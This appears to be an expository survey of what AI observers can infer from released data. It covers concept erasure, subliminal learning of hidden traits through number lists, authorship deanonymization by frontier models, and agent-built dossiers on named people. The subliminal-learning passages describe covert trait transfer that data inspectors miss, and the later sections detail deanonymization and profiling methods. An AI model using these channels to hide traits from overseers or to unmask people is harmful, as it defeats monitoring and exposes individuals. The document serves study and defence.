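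Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solved the problem for linear predictors. They proved that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex penalty, if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. This is the condition that defeats logistic regression in the parity example. Their edit is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average representation. W rescales the data so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Among all edits of this general form that achieve the guarantee, it changes the data least in mean square. For a concept with two values, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, it removes at most one direction. The language model BERT, a standard test case, has 768.

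If the concept is the parity of k bits, the bits are already uncorrelated with it, so the method returns them unchanged. The linear guarantee holds even though anyone can find the parity by counting the ones.

The guarantee is also narrower than the phrase "no linear predictor" suggests. Suppose one number in the edited representation is always 0 for women, and for men it is +1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so this number meets the condition. But the rule "above 0.5 means a man" is right for 95% of a group with equal numbers of men and women. The theorem covers average convex penalties, which don't include the share of right answers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the similar point about rankings that, even when the averages are equal, a linear score can be used to judge which of two people is more likely to belong to a group.

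Side information can also undo the guarantee. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trains separate linear predictors for each class of the task that a representation serves, and reports that low linear leakage overall does not generally mean low leakage within each class. Two-bit parity shows how this can happen, because once an observer knows the first bit, a linear predictor can recover the parity from the second.

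### What nonlinear predictors recover

A common test of stronger erasure uses Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies, each labeled with a binary gender and one of 28 occupations. The goal is to hide the gender and keep the occupation. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) use a version with 399,423 biographies. They note that nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after linear erasure. Their method projects the representation onto fewer dimensions, chosen so that the distributions for men and women match. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the erasure stronger.

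Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods, several of them nonlinear, against a range of nonlinear classifiers. After the best of these methods, the classifiers still guessed gender with an accuracy 8 percentage points above chance on BERT's ordinary representations. On a version of BERT fine-tuned for the occupation task, the gap was 14 points. On two collections of tweets, where the concept was race as judged by dialect, the gaps ranged from 9 to 13 points. (LEACE was not among the methods.)

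Such gaps are hard to close because removing one trace of a concept can expose another. The method in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) therefore trains a new neural network every eight rounds to find what the previous edits left behind. Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, instead minimizes a measure of dependence between the representation and the concept. The measure depends on whether some smooth function of one correlates with some smooth function of the other, and with a suitable choice of functions it is zero only when the two are fully independent. In their tests, this brought the classifiers down to about chance.

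Hiding gender also removes information about the occupation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compared methods at the point where a classifier's accuracy on gender had fallen to about 56%, roughly chance. With Obliviator, an older method, another classifier could still predict the occupation 56% of the time, or 61% if Obliviator had used the occupation labels during erasure. With Simai and colleagues' method, it was about 74%, without those labels. At least 13 points of the accuracy lost therefore came from Obliviator rather than from hiding gender. The loss also depends on the model that produced the representation. With representations from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and access to the occupation labels, Akbari and colleagues reached full erasure with only a mild loss.

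Some loss of useful information may be unavoidable. If most nurses in a dataset are women, then knowing that someone is a nurse is evidence about their gender, so no edit can remove all the information about gender while keeping all the information about who is a nurse. Simai and colleagues therefore assume in their proofs that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept being removed. They prove that an edit is perfect against every predictor if the edited representation is independent of the concept and a decoder can rebuild the original exactly from the edited version and the concept. But they acknowledge that they don't prove training meets these conditions. The main evidence that a particular edited representation is safe is still that some classifiers failed to recover the concept, and a later classifier may succeed.

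### Numbers that carry a preference

Families of predictors can differ in more than strength. Cloud and colleagues (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026) reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that appear unrelated to it, an effect they call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only answers that consist entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these answers, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it often names cats.

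The effect can be very large. Nief and colleagues ran the experiment with wolves on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before training, 8.9% of the answers mentioned wolves. After training with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of each conversation, the figure was up to 50.4%. It reached 97.9% when the system prompt called the model ChatGPT during both training and testing. When they tested that same student with Qwen's default prompt, the figure was 0.9%. Someone who tested this student only with the default prompt would have concluded that the numbers in its training data carried no information about wolves.

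Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this systematically with two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. It compared students with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that named the target animal with a higher probability than every control, and by how many percentage points those students exceeded their matched controls.

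| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data (Pythia) | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights and data order (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different size (Pythia) | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

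So a shared base model is not strictly necessary, as researchers had suspected, but it makes a great difference. Tang and colleagues also weaken the claim in Nief and colleagues' title. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappears when they train all the weights, but Tang and colleagues still observed it in a small Pythia model.

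*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why copies have an advantage. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activity, pushes its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal acts largely like one such vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The vector produces a trait, such as a love of cats, but it also has side effects on number choices that are specific to one model's weights. A copy that learns to reproduce those side effects also acquires the trait. A different model lacks this link between the trait and the number choices. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo-3 with its own vector for a trait,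 it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had produced under the same trait.

Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number comes first in a biased teacher's answers. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies, then generated new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. An analyst with a table of the frequencies could perhaps have noticed something odd about the numbers, but would not have learned from it which animal was involved. Someone can find that out by asking a student with the right weights.

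In terms of usable information, a larger family of predictors is guaranteed to leave no more uncertainty than a smaller one only if it contains the smaller one. The filter's rules, a copy of Qwen and a model from another company are not nested in this way. A more capable model can therefore extract less information from the numbers than a copy of the teacher does. The copy has a kind of side information, because its own weights contain information about how a preference for cats affects the choice of numbers.

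The advantage of copies can shrink when the release contains more than numbers. When Tang and colleagues also let students learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word or word fragment, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and copies no longer had a consistent advantage. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work suggesting that ordinary text may also cross between models more easily than numbers do. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had a biased teacher paraphrase texts and strictly filtered the results for accuracy. The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it.

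Inspectors who read such data for forbidden content, or give it to the most capable model they can find, may therefore be using the wrong observer. A copy of the model that generated the data could be a better observer, although even a copy would miss some traits. In experiments for *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which presents a method for detecting and blocking these transfers, a teacher's summaries passed on a preference for whales nearly 100% of the time but never a preference for giraffes.

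## What have AI systems inferred from material that people thought harmless?

People who write under a pseudonym assume that readers can't work out who they are from the text, or that nobody will go to the trouble. Since 2023, researchers have tested both assumptions on real people's writing. How much an AI system can infer depends heavily on what other information it has, but some of the most surprising results come from tests that gave it almost none.

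### One text and no search

In an early test, from the same study as the hook-turn example, Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments from 520 real Reddit profiles and asked for eight traits, including age, income and location. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85% right on its first guess. People had made the answer key by reading the same profiles, so a high score meant that the model's answers matched those of careful human readers. The model was much faster and cheaper than they were, but the test couldn't show whether it inferred anything they had missed.

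Guessing an author's name is much harder than guessing an income bracket, because almost anyone could have written a given text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name an author from a single text. The models had no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples.

The largest test used 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published the reviews or revealed who wrote which, so no model can have learned the answers from its training data. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study, had access because he had been a program co-chair. He ran this test alone, with the approval of his university's ethics board. The table shows how often each model named the right person.

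| Model | Developer | Reviews with the right author named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4% |

The models ran at default settings, with high reasoning effort for Fable and DeepSeek's model and medium effort for the other three. Answers with abbreviated first names or missing middle names counted as correct. If they are not counted, Fable's figure is 50.2%.

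All five models read the same reviews, so the mutual information between review and author is the same in every row of the table. Only the usable information differs, and success rates vary tenfold. If the conference had checked its reviewers' anonymity with DeepSeek's model alone, it would have concluded that about 95% of the reviews were safe.

Even Fable's score improved with side information from one public web page. When Daumé gave it the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on 2,000 of the reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so Fable got about nine in ten of the answers it could have got right.

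Desai and colleagues also collected texts published after the release of Opus 5.5 in September 2026, too recently to be in Fable's training data. Fable named the reviewer for 78% of the reviews from Nature journals, a co-author for 46% of the research papers on language technology, and the username for 31% of the Reddit comments.

### Knowing the author and thinking for longer

The models did best on people whose writing they had probably seen a lot of. Desai and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, so they gave each model a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable named the right author for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0.

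Fable also identified people more often when they had a larger public presence. It matched 69% of comments to the right username when the Reddit user had posted more than 500 times in the forum over the previous year, but only 2% when the user had been inactive there. It correctly attributed every story by fiction writers whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site, but only 4% of the stories by writers with no Goodreads profile.

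This familiarity is side information stored in the model's weights. Authors can't remove it, because deleting an old account doesn't change a model that has already trained on its contents.

Side information can also build up after the material is released. Fable's knowledge extends to June 2026, so what an ICML reviewer published between 2020 and 2026 presumably helped the model recognize a review they had written earlier. A reviewer who weighed the risk in 2020 could not have known how much they would later publish.

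Models can also identify more authors when they use more computation. Desai and colleagues gave three models the same Reddit comments at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. The weights stayed the same, so any improvement came from the extra computation. On accounts that Fable rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest. On very familiar accounts it was about 90% throughout, and on unfamiliar ones it was 0% until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. The "little familiar" figure comes from just 19 accounts, but Opus and Argon also improved most on slightly familiar accounts, by 21 and 12 percentage points. A model that fails to name an author may therefore succeed on the same text, with the same weights, if it is given more time to reason.

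### Subject matter and style

A review for the journal *Nature Sustainability* gives an idea of the clues. The reviewer mentioned being mainly a wellbeing researcher and raised a specialist point about whether economic growth makes countries happier in the long run. The spelling was British and the syntax faintly non-native. None of these details identifies anyone alone, but Fable combined them and named the right person. (The reviewer had signed the published review, so the study exposed no secret.)

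A model's explanation of an answer may not describe how it reached that answer, so an experiment is better evidence. Desai and colleagues took 34 new papers and asked Opus to name two researchers who work on the problem each paper addresses. Given only five keywords about the topic, Opus named a co-author of 12% of the papers. Given the title and abstract, it named a co-author of 53%. When they gave it the full text and asked who wrote the paper, it named a co-author of 76%. Much of this success must therefore come from associating researchers with topics, although the full text also helps.

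One user's informal tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, support the same conclusion. In the online discussion *claude knows who you are*, this user reports four successes and four failures, and writes that the successes looked more like matching content than recognizing a style. The model also identified another writer from the opening part of a blog post, but not from much shorter excerpts. Desai and colleagues also got better results with longer texts. Fable identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories.

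### Who was in the sample, and who gets wrongly accused

These success rates apply to people who write a lot in public, such as ICML reviewers, who publish research under their own names. The Reddit figure is an average across forums, where the rate ranged from 79% in one for C++ programmers to 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI developers may have collected more text from the programming forums to make their models better at coding. When they repeated the Reddit test five times, Fable gave the right answer all five times for only 0.4% of comments by users it had no information about. For someone who has written little online, a single unsigned comment is still fairly safe from this kind of attack.

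Fable also fails often, even with ICML reviewers. An observer who wants to avoid mistakes can ignore answers for which the model states low confidence. On the recent public texts, Fable was right 27% of the time. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Per hundred texts, someone who acted only on these answers would keep about 22 of the 27 correct identifications and make about three false accusations. Only 0.3% of all answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%.

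DeepSeek's model was the weakest observer in the table but had the highest average confidence, and 5.1% of its answers were confidently wrong in this sense. A person who trusts it is more likely to blame someone who had nothing to do with the text.

Someone could also plant evidence by having a model imitate a person's writing. Desai and colleagues gave Opus only the usernames and forums of Reddit accounts and had it write two comments in the style of each. For 45% of the accounts that Opus knew well and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one of the two imitations to the account being imitated. It is unknown whether such an imitation would fool a human reader.

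### Attempts at disguise

Desai and colleagues tested rewriting as a defence. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content, then asked Opus and Argon who had written them. Rewriting worked best on a set of peer reviews from researchers' private files, where accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. Opus's accuracy fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, and only from 35% to 31% on papers. Rewriting gave well-known writers little protection. Opus identified who wrote 32 of 34 stories by writers it knew very well, and still identified 27.5 on average after rewriting. The test did not include Fable, the strongest observer in the study, so the protection may be weaker than measured here.

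Letting an AI system write the whole text appears to hide the author better. The detection program Pangram flagged 770 of 1,559 public peer reviews as AI-generated, and the models named the person behind only 1% to 4% of these. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers had asked the models for a human author. Still, a text written mostly by an AI system contains fewer of the person's habits.

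Model developers could make their systems refuse such requests, but refusals can be rare, and their frequency depends on how the request is sent. Fable gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments through the programming interface that the researchers used, and for 323 of them through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers.

### What people expect a model to infer

Most people check whether a post gives anything away by reading it over, not by testing it on a model. In *Beyond PII*, Synthia Wang, Nick Feamster and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works. They asked 240 people in the United States to judge whether a language model could infer personal traits from short texts, and then to rewrite texts to prevent it.

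The participants judged the risk only a little better than chance. Their rewrites blocked the inference in 28% of cases, which was better than Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details from text, but worse than ChatGPT's rewrites. Participants paraphrased most often, but paraphrasing was the least effective method. Replacing specific details with general ones or making the text ambiguous worked better.

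The weakness of paraphrasing is consistent with the results on authorship, because a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the facts, which often identify the writer. A reworded complaint about a hook turn still points to Melbourne, even if the writer sees no clue in it.

### Search and combination

In the examples so far, the models had only the text and what they learned in training. A search engine lets them look for other things the same person has released. Researchers have long known that a combination of dull facts can identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. It also cites Narayanan and Shmatikov, who linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Such attacks needed structured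 data or a lot of work by a skilled investigator, whereas language models can work directly from ordinary posts.

Lermen and colleagues chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so that their real names could be checked. A language model summarized each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the summary. They then gave the summary to an AI agent with web search. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong person in 25, so 90% of the names it gave were right. It gave no name for almost all the other users. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

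These users had openly linked their accounts to their names, so they had no reason to be careful about what they posted, which made them easy targets. The researchers write that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify.

Another test in the same study drew on transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some details to protect the participants. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the transcripts of the 33 who had talked about their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged 9 of these identifications correct. They checked the matches by hand because no answer key exists, and they say the true rate is uncertain. If they are right, at least nine people could be identified from details that whoever edited the transcripts had judged harmless.

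Nobody can tell how much of a web-searching agent's success is due to the search engine, so Lermen and colleagues built a separate system that matches accounts within a fixed collection of profiles. They set it to answer only when it was confident enough that 99% of its matches would be right. At this level of accuracy, the new system linked 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older method adapted from the Netflix attack. Most of the gain came from having a model reason about a shortlist of likely candidates. Without that step, the system linked 4.4%.

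Here too the results depend heavily on the material. On a harder task, linking the same person's accounts across Reddit's film forums, the new system found 2.8% of the matches at the same precision, while the older method found none.

The 99% figure also depends on everyone the observer looks for being in the collection. Out of 1,000 such users, the system would link about 451 correctly and 5 wrongly. If only 10 of the 1,000 had a profile there, and the system guessed wrongly as often as before, it would make about 5 correct matches and 5 wrong ones, so about half its matches would be wrong. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary accounts, but even if it does, a match is much less reliable when the person may not be in the collection.

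### Dossiers on known people

An observer may already know someone's name and want to find out everything else. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that writes a dossier on a named person from sources that anyone can query online. Antipov (2026) describes the experiment in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, written for the Russian site SecurityLab. The researchers produced dossiers on about 140 people who had agreed in advance. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The agent's sources included commercial databases, some of which cover past data leaks.

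Eighty-nine of the volunteers read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire. They rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and about 80% found at least one fact they had thought extremely hard to discover. The median participant was surprised by 11 findings. Paleka and colleagues report that in one case the agent compared the dates of two relationships and found that they overlapped, and that the participant confirmed an affair they had thought "well hidden". In another case, the agent worked out a home address from the letters and number in a family's email domain, though the participant didn't think the address was recorded anywhere online.

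The affair became apparent only when sources were combined. One gave dates for one relationship and another gave dates for the other, and each would have looked harmless to the person who posted it. Even a careful person can't control everything that gets released, because other people often have some of the information. Antipov notes that some of the surprising findings came from things relatives and acquaintances had left online.

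The researchers also compared the agent with three professional private investigators. Both had to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and home addresses. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services. According to Antipov, the investigators answered 55% of the questions correctly after about four hours, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16, and reached 78% with an average budget of $70.

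The sample was small, at seven people, and the investigators were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they couldn't interview anyone, visit places or use some offline sources. The volunteers may also differ from the general public. Someone with a secret they badly want to keep is less likely to sign up for such a study, and a dossier on someone with almost no online presence would have been short.

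The dossiers also contained errors, and almost 97% of the participants found at least one. In a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the statements were false and about another 2% remained unclear. The 97% and 3% figures are compatible because a dossier contains many statements. If each statement has an independent 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 statements will contain at least one false statement about 97% of the time.

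Some errors were funny, as when the agent mistook a family cat with a Facebook page for the participant's sister. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article on the study by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes a more serious one, in which the agent wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements. The participant said that such a charge could end a career. Of the false statements that the study assessed, 13% could have caused significant harm. Readers who find the rest of a long dossier accurate have little reason to doubt a false paragraph in it.

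False information did not help the person who planted it. 爱范儿 describes a small test in which one volunteer changed their birth year and home town on social platforms, adjusted some dates on LinkedIn, and thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper. The agent compared its sources and wrote in the dossier that the person was deliberately obscuring their details. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, making the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking. The test had one volunteer and the changes were mild, so a more elaborate deception might still work.

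AI models can also infer where a photograph was taken. Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, gave 11 models 500 photographs, including selfies from private settings, and asked where they were taken. The models consistently located them better than people without special training. People who do this as a hobby or a profession would be a harder comparison, but most people who post a selfie picture a viewer without special training.

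### Lower cost or greater ability?

An observer can become more capable by doing familiar work for less money, or by drawing conclusions that were impossible before. Lermen and colleagues attribute their results mainly to lower cost. They argue that their models use clues a skilled investigator would recognize, as Staab and colleagues had observed about their own results. Paleka and colleagues also say that cost has always protected privacy online, because the average person "was never worth the effort of an investigation".

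Lower cost alone is enough to break an informal certificate. Participants in the dossier study gave a median estimate of 30 hours for a person to compile the same material. At the investigators' average rate, that is about $2,200 per dossier, or $2.2 million for a thousand people. The agent would cost about $100,000 for the same thousand. Few people have an enemy who would spend $2,200 on them, so most were safe from an observer who had to pick targets. An observer who can afford to investigate everyone doesn't need a reason to pick a particular person. People's assumption about the observer's motive therefore fails, because they had imagined someone with a special interest in them and not someone interested in the whole population.

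The results from single texts are harder to explain by cost. Desai and colleagues didn't test people on the reviews, so nobody knows how well an experienced researcher would do. Someone who has organized conferences for years can probably recognize some colleagues by their favourite objections. But no single person knows all of the work of thousands of machine learning researchers, the habits of C++ programmers on Reddit, and the prose of contemporary short-story writers.

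Automated methods had some success at identifying authors before language models. Desai and colleagues mention Hill and Provost, who in 2003 identified who wrote a paper 40% to 45% of the time from its citations alone. Many of the more recent studies that Desai and colleagues cite, however, relied on a limited pool of candidates or on lookup tools, neither of which Fable had.

A team of people could in principle compare each of the 15,136 reviews with the published work of each of the 3,342 reviewers. At one minute per comparison, the roughly 50 million comparisons would take one person 96 years without a break. Whether this counts as impossible or just slow depends partly on the definition. The time-bounded observer behind epiplexity can't use information that takes too long to extract, so for such an observer a large enough difference in the time needed is a difference in ability.

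The contest with the private investigators offers some evidence for both views. At 55%, the agent and the investigators were equally good and differed only in price. With its larger budget, the agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had answered. This suggests greater ability, although the investigators stopped after about four hours and might have found some of those answers with a longer search. Among the survey participants, 12% doubted that a specialist could have produced their dossier at all.

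Someone who wants to stay anonymous can delete old accounts and keep different parts of their life on different sites. This makes a search longer and more expensive, which helps against an observer who is short of time or money. It helps much less against a model that has already learned the person's writing style and can identify them from one new text.

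## What does it prove when an attacking model fails to find the secret?

A failed attack proves only that one attacker, with the training, information and time it had, did not find the secret. Another attacker may still find it in the same release. But if an attacker who has seen the release does better than anyone could without it, the release must contain information about the secret. Testing can therefore set a lower limit on how much a release leaks, but not an upper limit.

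For a secret with two equally likely values, a formula gives the "at least". If an attacker guesses right with probability a, the release contains at least

1 + a·log2(a) + (1 − a)·log2(1 − a)

bits about the secret. That is 0.53 bits for an attacker who is right 90% of the time and 0.03 bits for one who is right 60% of the time. At 50% the formula gives zero, so the release could contain nothing or the whole bit. In the parity example, logistic regression stays at 50% although anyone who counts the ones is always right. The formula also gives 0.53 bits for an attacker who is right only 10% of the time, because someone could simply reverse its answers.

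If an attacking model fails to find the secret in any of 300 randomly chosen texts, its success rate on texts of that kind is probably below 1%. But this limit applies only to that model, as the tenfold difference between models on the ICML reviews shows.

An attacking model's failure to find the secret proves that no predictor in the same family could find it only if the search was guaranteed to find the best predictor in that family. Researchers can be sure of that for linear predictors, but not for large neural networks.

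### An adversary at chance level

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, gave an early demonstration. They trained a small neural network, the encoder, to turn tweets into lists of numbers, which a classifier then used for a simple task, such as telling whether the tweet had come with a happy or an unhappy emoji. To try to keep information about the writer's race, gender or age out of the numbers, they trained an adversary to guess the trait from them, and at the same time trained the encoder to make the adversary fail. They balanced the data so that blind guessing would be right half the time.

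With race as the trait and emoji as the task, the adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, which looks like complete success. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture and data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets the encoder had not seen in training. The table shows the attacker's accuracy in all four settings. The adversary was at about 50% in each.

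| Task of the encoder | Trait | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

(The race labels came from a statistical model of dialect and location, so they are only a proxy.)

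The training removed some information, but very little about gender and age. The attacker was no larger than the adversary, so its size can't explain the gap. The gap probably arose because the adversary was trained on numbers that kept changing as the encoder adapted to it, while the attacker was trained on fixed ones. Elazar and Goldberg called the gap surprising and checked whether the encoder had removed the information only from the tweets it was trained on. Attackers also beat chance on those tweets, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the information remained there too.

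Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. An adversary with 8,000 hidden units instead of 300 lowered the attacker's accuracy on gender from 58.5% to 55.4%, but raised it on age from 57.3% to 59.8%. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% in the first setting in the table, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should trust the score of an adversary that took part in the training. Their own attacker is a better test, but it is still only one attacker, so 54.8% is not an upper limit on the accuracy other attackers could reach.

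### Rewriting a text until a model stops guessing

Adversarial anonymization applies the same idea to the text itself. Staab and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2025), a follow-up to their study of Reddit profiles. An attacking language model reads the text and lists the traits it can infer, with its reasons. An anonymizer, which may be the same model with different instructions, then rewrites the text to remove the clues to those traits. The cycle repeats until the attacking model finds nothing more or the process reaches a fixed number of rounds.

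*AgentStealth* (Shao, Pu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an invented post. The writer mentions "travelling with my husband", and the attacker answers "married" with a certainty of 5 out of 5. The anonymizer changes "my husband" to "a partner", and the certainty drops to 4. In the next version the writer travels "with others", and the certainty drops to 2. By then the attacker's first guess is "in a relationship". The usual score counts only whether the first guess is right, so it would record this as full protection, even though the attacker's first guess is still that the writer has a partner.

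The best anonymizers are large models that run on a company's servers, so people have to send that company the private text they want to protect. Several newer methods therefore use models small enough to run on a home computer. These methods differ in which attacker they learn from.

Shao and colleagues made AgentStealth by training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of attacks and rewrites, then rewarding it when its own attacks failed on its rewrites. An attacker's first guess was wrong for 63.7% of the traits, compared with 56.7% for adversarial anonymization with the untrained model. Training on the examples had already brought the figure to 62.6%, so practice against itself added only about one percentage point.

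*Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds an arbitrator that checks each of the attacker's inferences and drops those it classifies as unfounded or trivial. Small models often detect clues that aren't there, and a text rewritten to remove them soon loses its meaning. The same small model serves as attacker, arbitrator and rewriter. The rewritten texts were tested against a separate attacker, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which has 685 billion parameters. On synthetic Reddit conversations, it inferred 44.4% of the traits from the original texts and 21.3% from the rewritten ones.

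In this method, a clue leads to a change only if the small model detects it and then confirms that it is real. Human annotators found that the arbitrator wrongly dismissed about 5% of genuine leaks when it ran on Llama and about 14% when it ran on Qwen2.5-7B. Those rates cover only leaks that the small attacker had flagged. Duan and colleagues write that they can't guarantee protection against future models that reason much better or attackers with a lot of background knowledge.

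The clearest evidence about tuning against a weak attacker comes from Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's *GRASP* (2026). They also trained Llama-3.1-8B against a frozen earlier version of itself, but they tested the results with GLM-5, a much stronger attacker that was not used in training. On the harder of two test sets, GLM-5 inferred 78.1% of the traits from the original texts and 33.2% from the most private rewrites.

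Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also trained a variant that lost reward only when the frozen attacker guessed *correctly*. The standard version loses reward for any confident guess, right or wrong, so it has to remove the clue. The variant learned to leave clues in place and disguise them just enough for that attacker to get them wrong. GLM-5 saw through many of the disguises, inferring 43.0% of the traits from the variant's text on the harder set, against 37.7% from the standard version's text in the same comparison. The variant also preserved more of the meaning, so lighter editing may explain part of the difference.

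Repeating the evaluation with two other models, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, changed the figures, but GRASP still scored better overall than SEAL, an earlier small anonymizer. A ranking can also depend on the texts. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps personal details if they serve the writer's purpose. On one collection of texts, the attacker inferred slightly fewer traits after this method than after adversarial anonymization (35.3% against 36.5%), but on another it inferred more (41.0% against 33.4%).

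### Attackers that practise on protected text

GLM-5 and DeepSeek's model were strong, but neither had trained on the rewritten texts it was attacking. Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes (2026), in *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, measured how much such training helps an attacker. They studied rewriting under differential privacy, a framework that adds controlled random noise to limit what a release can reveal. Their program turns each word or phrase into a point in a space of meanings, moves the point at random, and prints the word or phrase nearest to where it lands. In one example, "Great website, products and customer service!" became "anthemic help create, and products or services!"

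They trained a classifier on reviews by ten of the most active writers on Yelp, a review site, to tell which of the ten had written each review. A static attacker trains on ordinary reviews and then has to identify who wrote scrambled ones. An adaptive attacker first runs its training reviews through the same scrambling program. The table shows the attackers' F1 scores, which combine missed and false identifications and are 100 for a perfect attacker. Each score is an average over five ways of dividing up the text, with the noise spread evenly.

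| Privacy budget per review (lower means more noise) | Static attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 18.7 | 14.6 | 77.5 |
| 187 | 30.8 | 81.4 |
| 935 | 72.8 | 88.8 |
| Original text | 94.4 | 94.4 |

A tester who tried only the static attacker would conclude that the reviews with the most noise were nearly anonymous. The static attacker failed mainly because the scrambled text was unfamiliar to it. The adaptive attacker used the same kind of model and needed only a copy of the program, which Meisenbacher and colleagues have published.

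The same reviews had become useless for their intended purpose. The score of a classifier meant to separate positive from negative reviews fell from 87.8 to 48.1. It was exactly the same in every run, which suggests that the classifier always gave the same answer. So the noise hid the writers' opinions of the restaurants better than it hid their identities. The program leaves very common words such as "the" unchanged, which may have helped to identify the writers.

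### When a misled attacker looks like privacy

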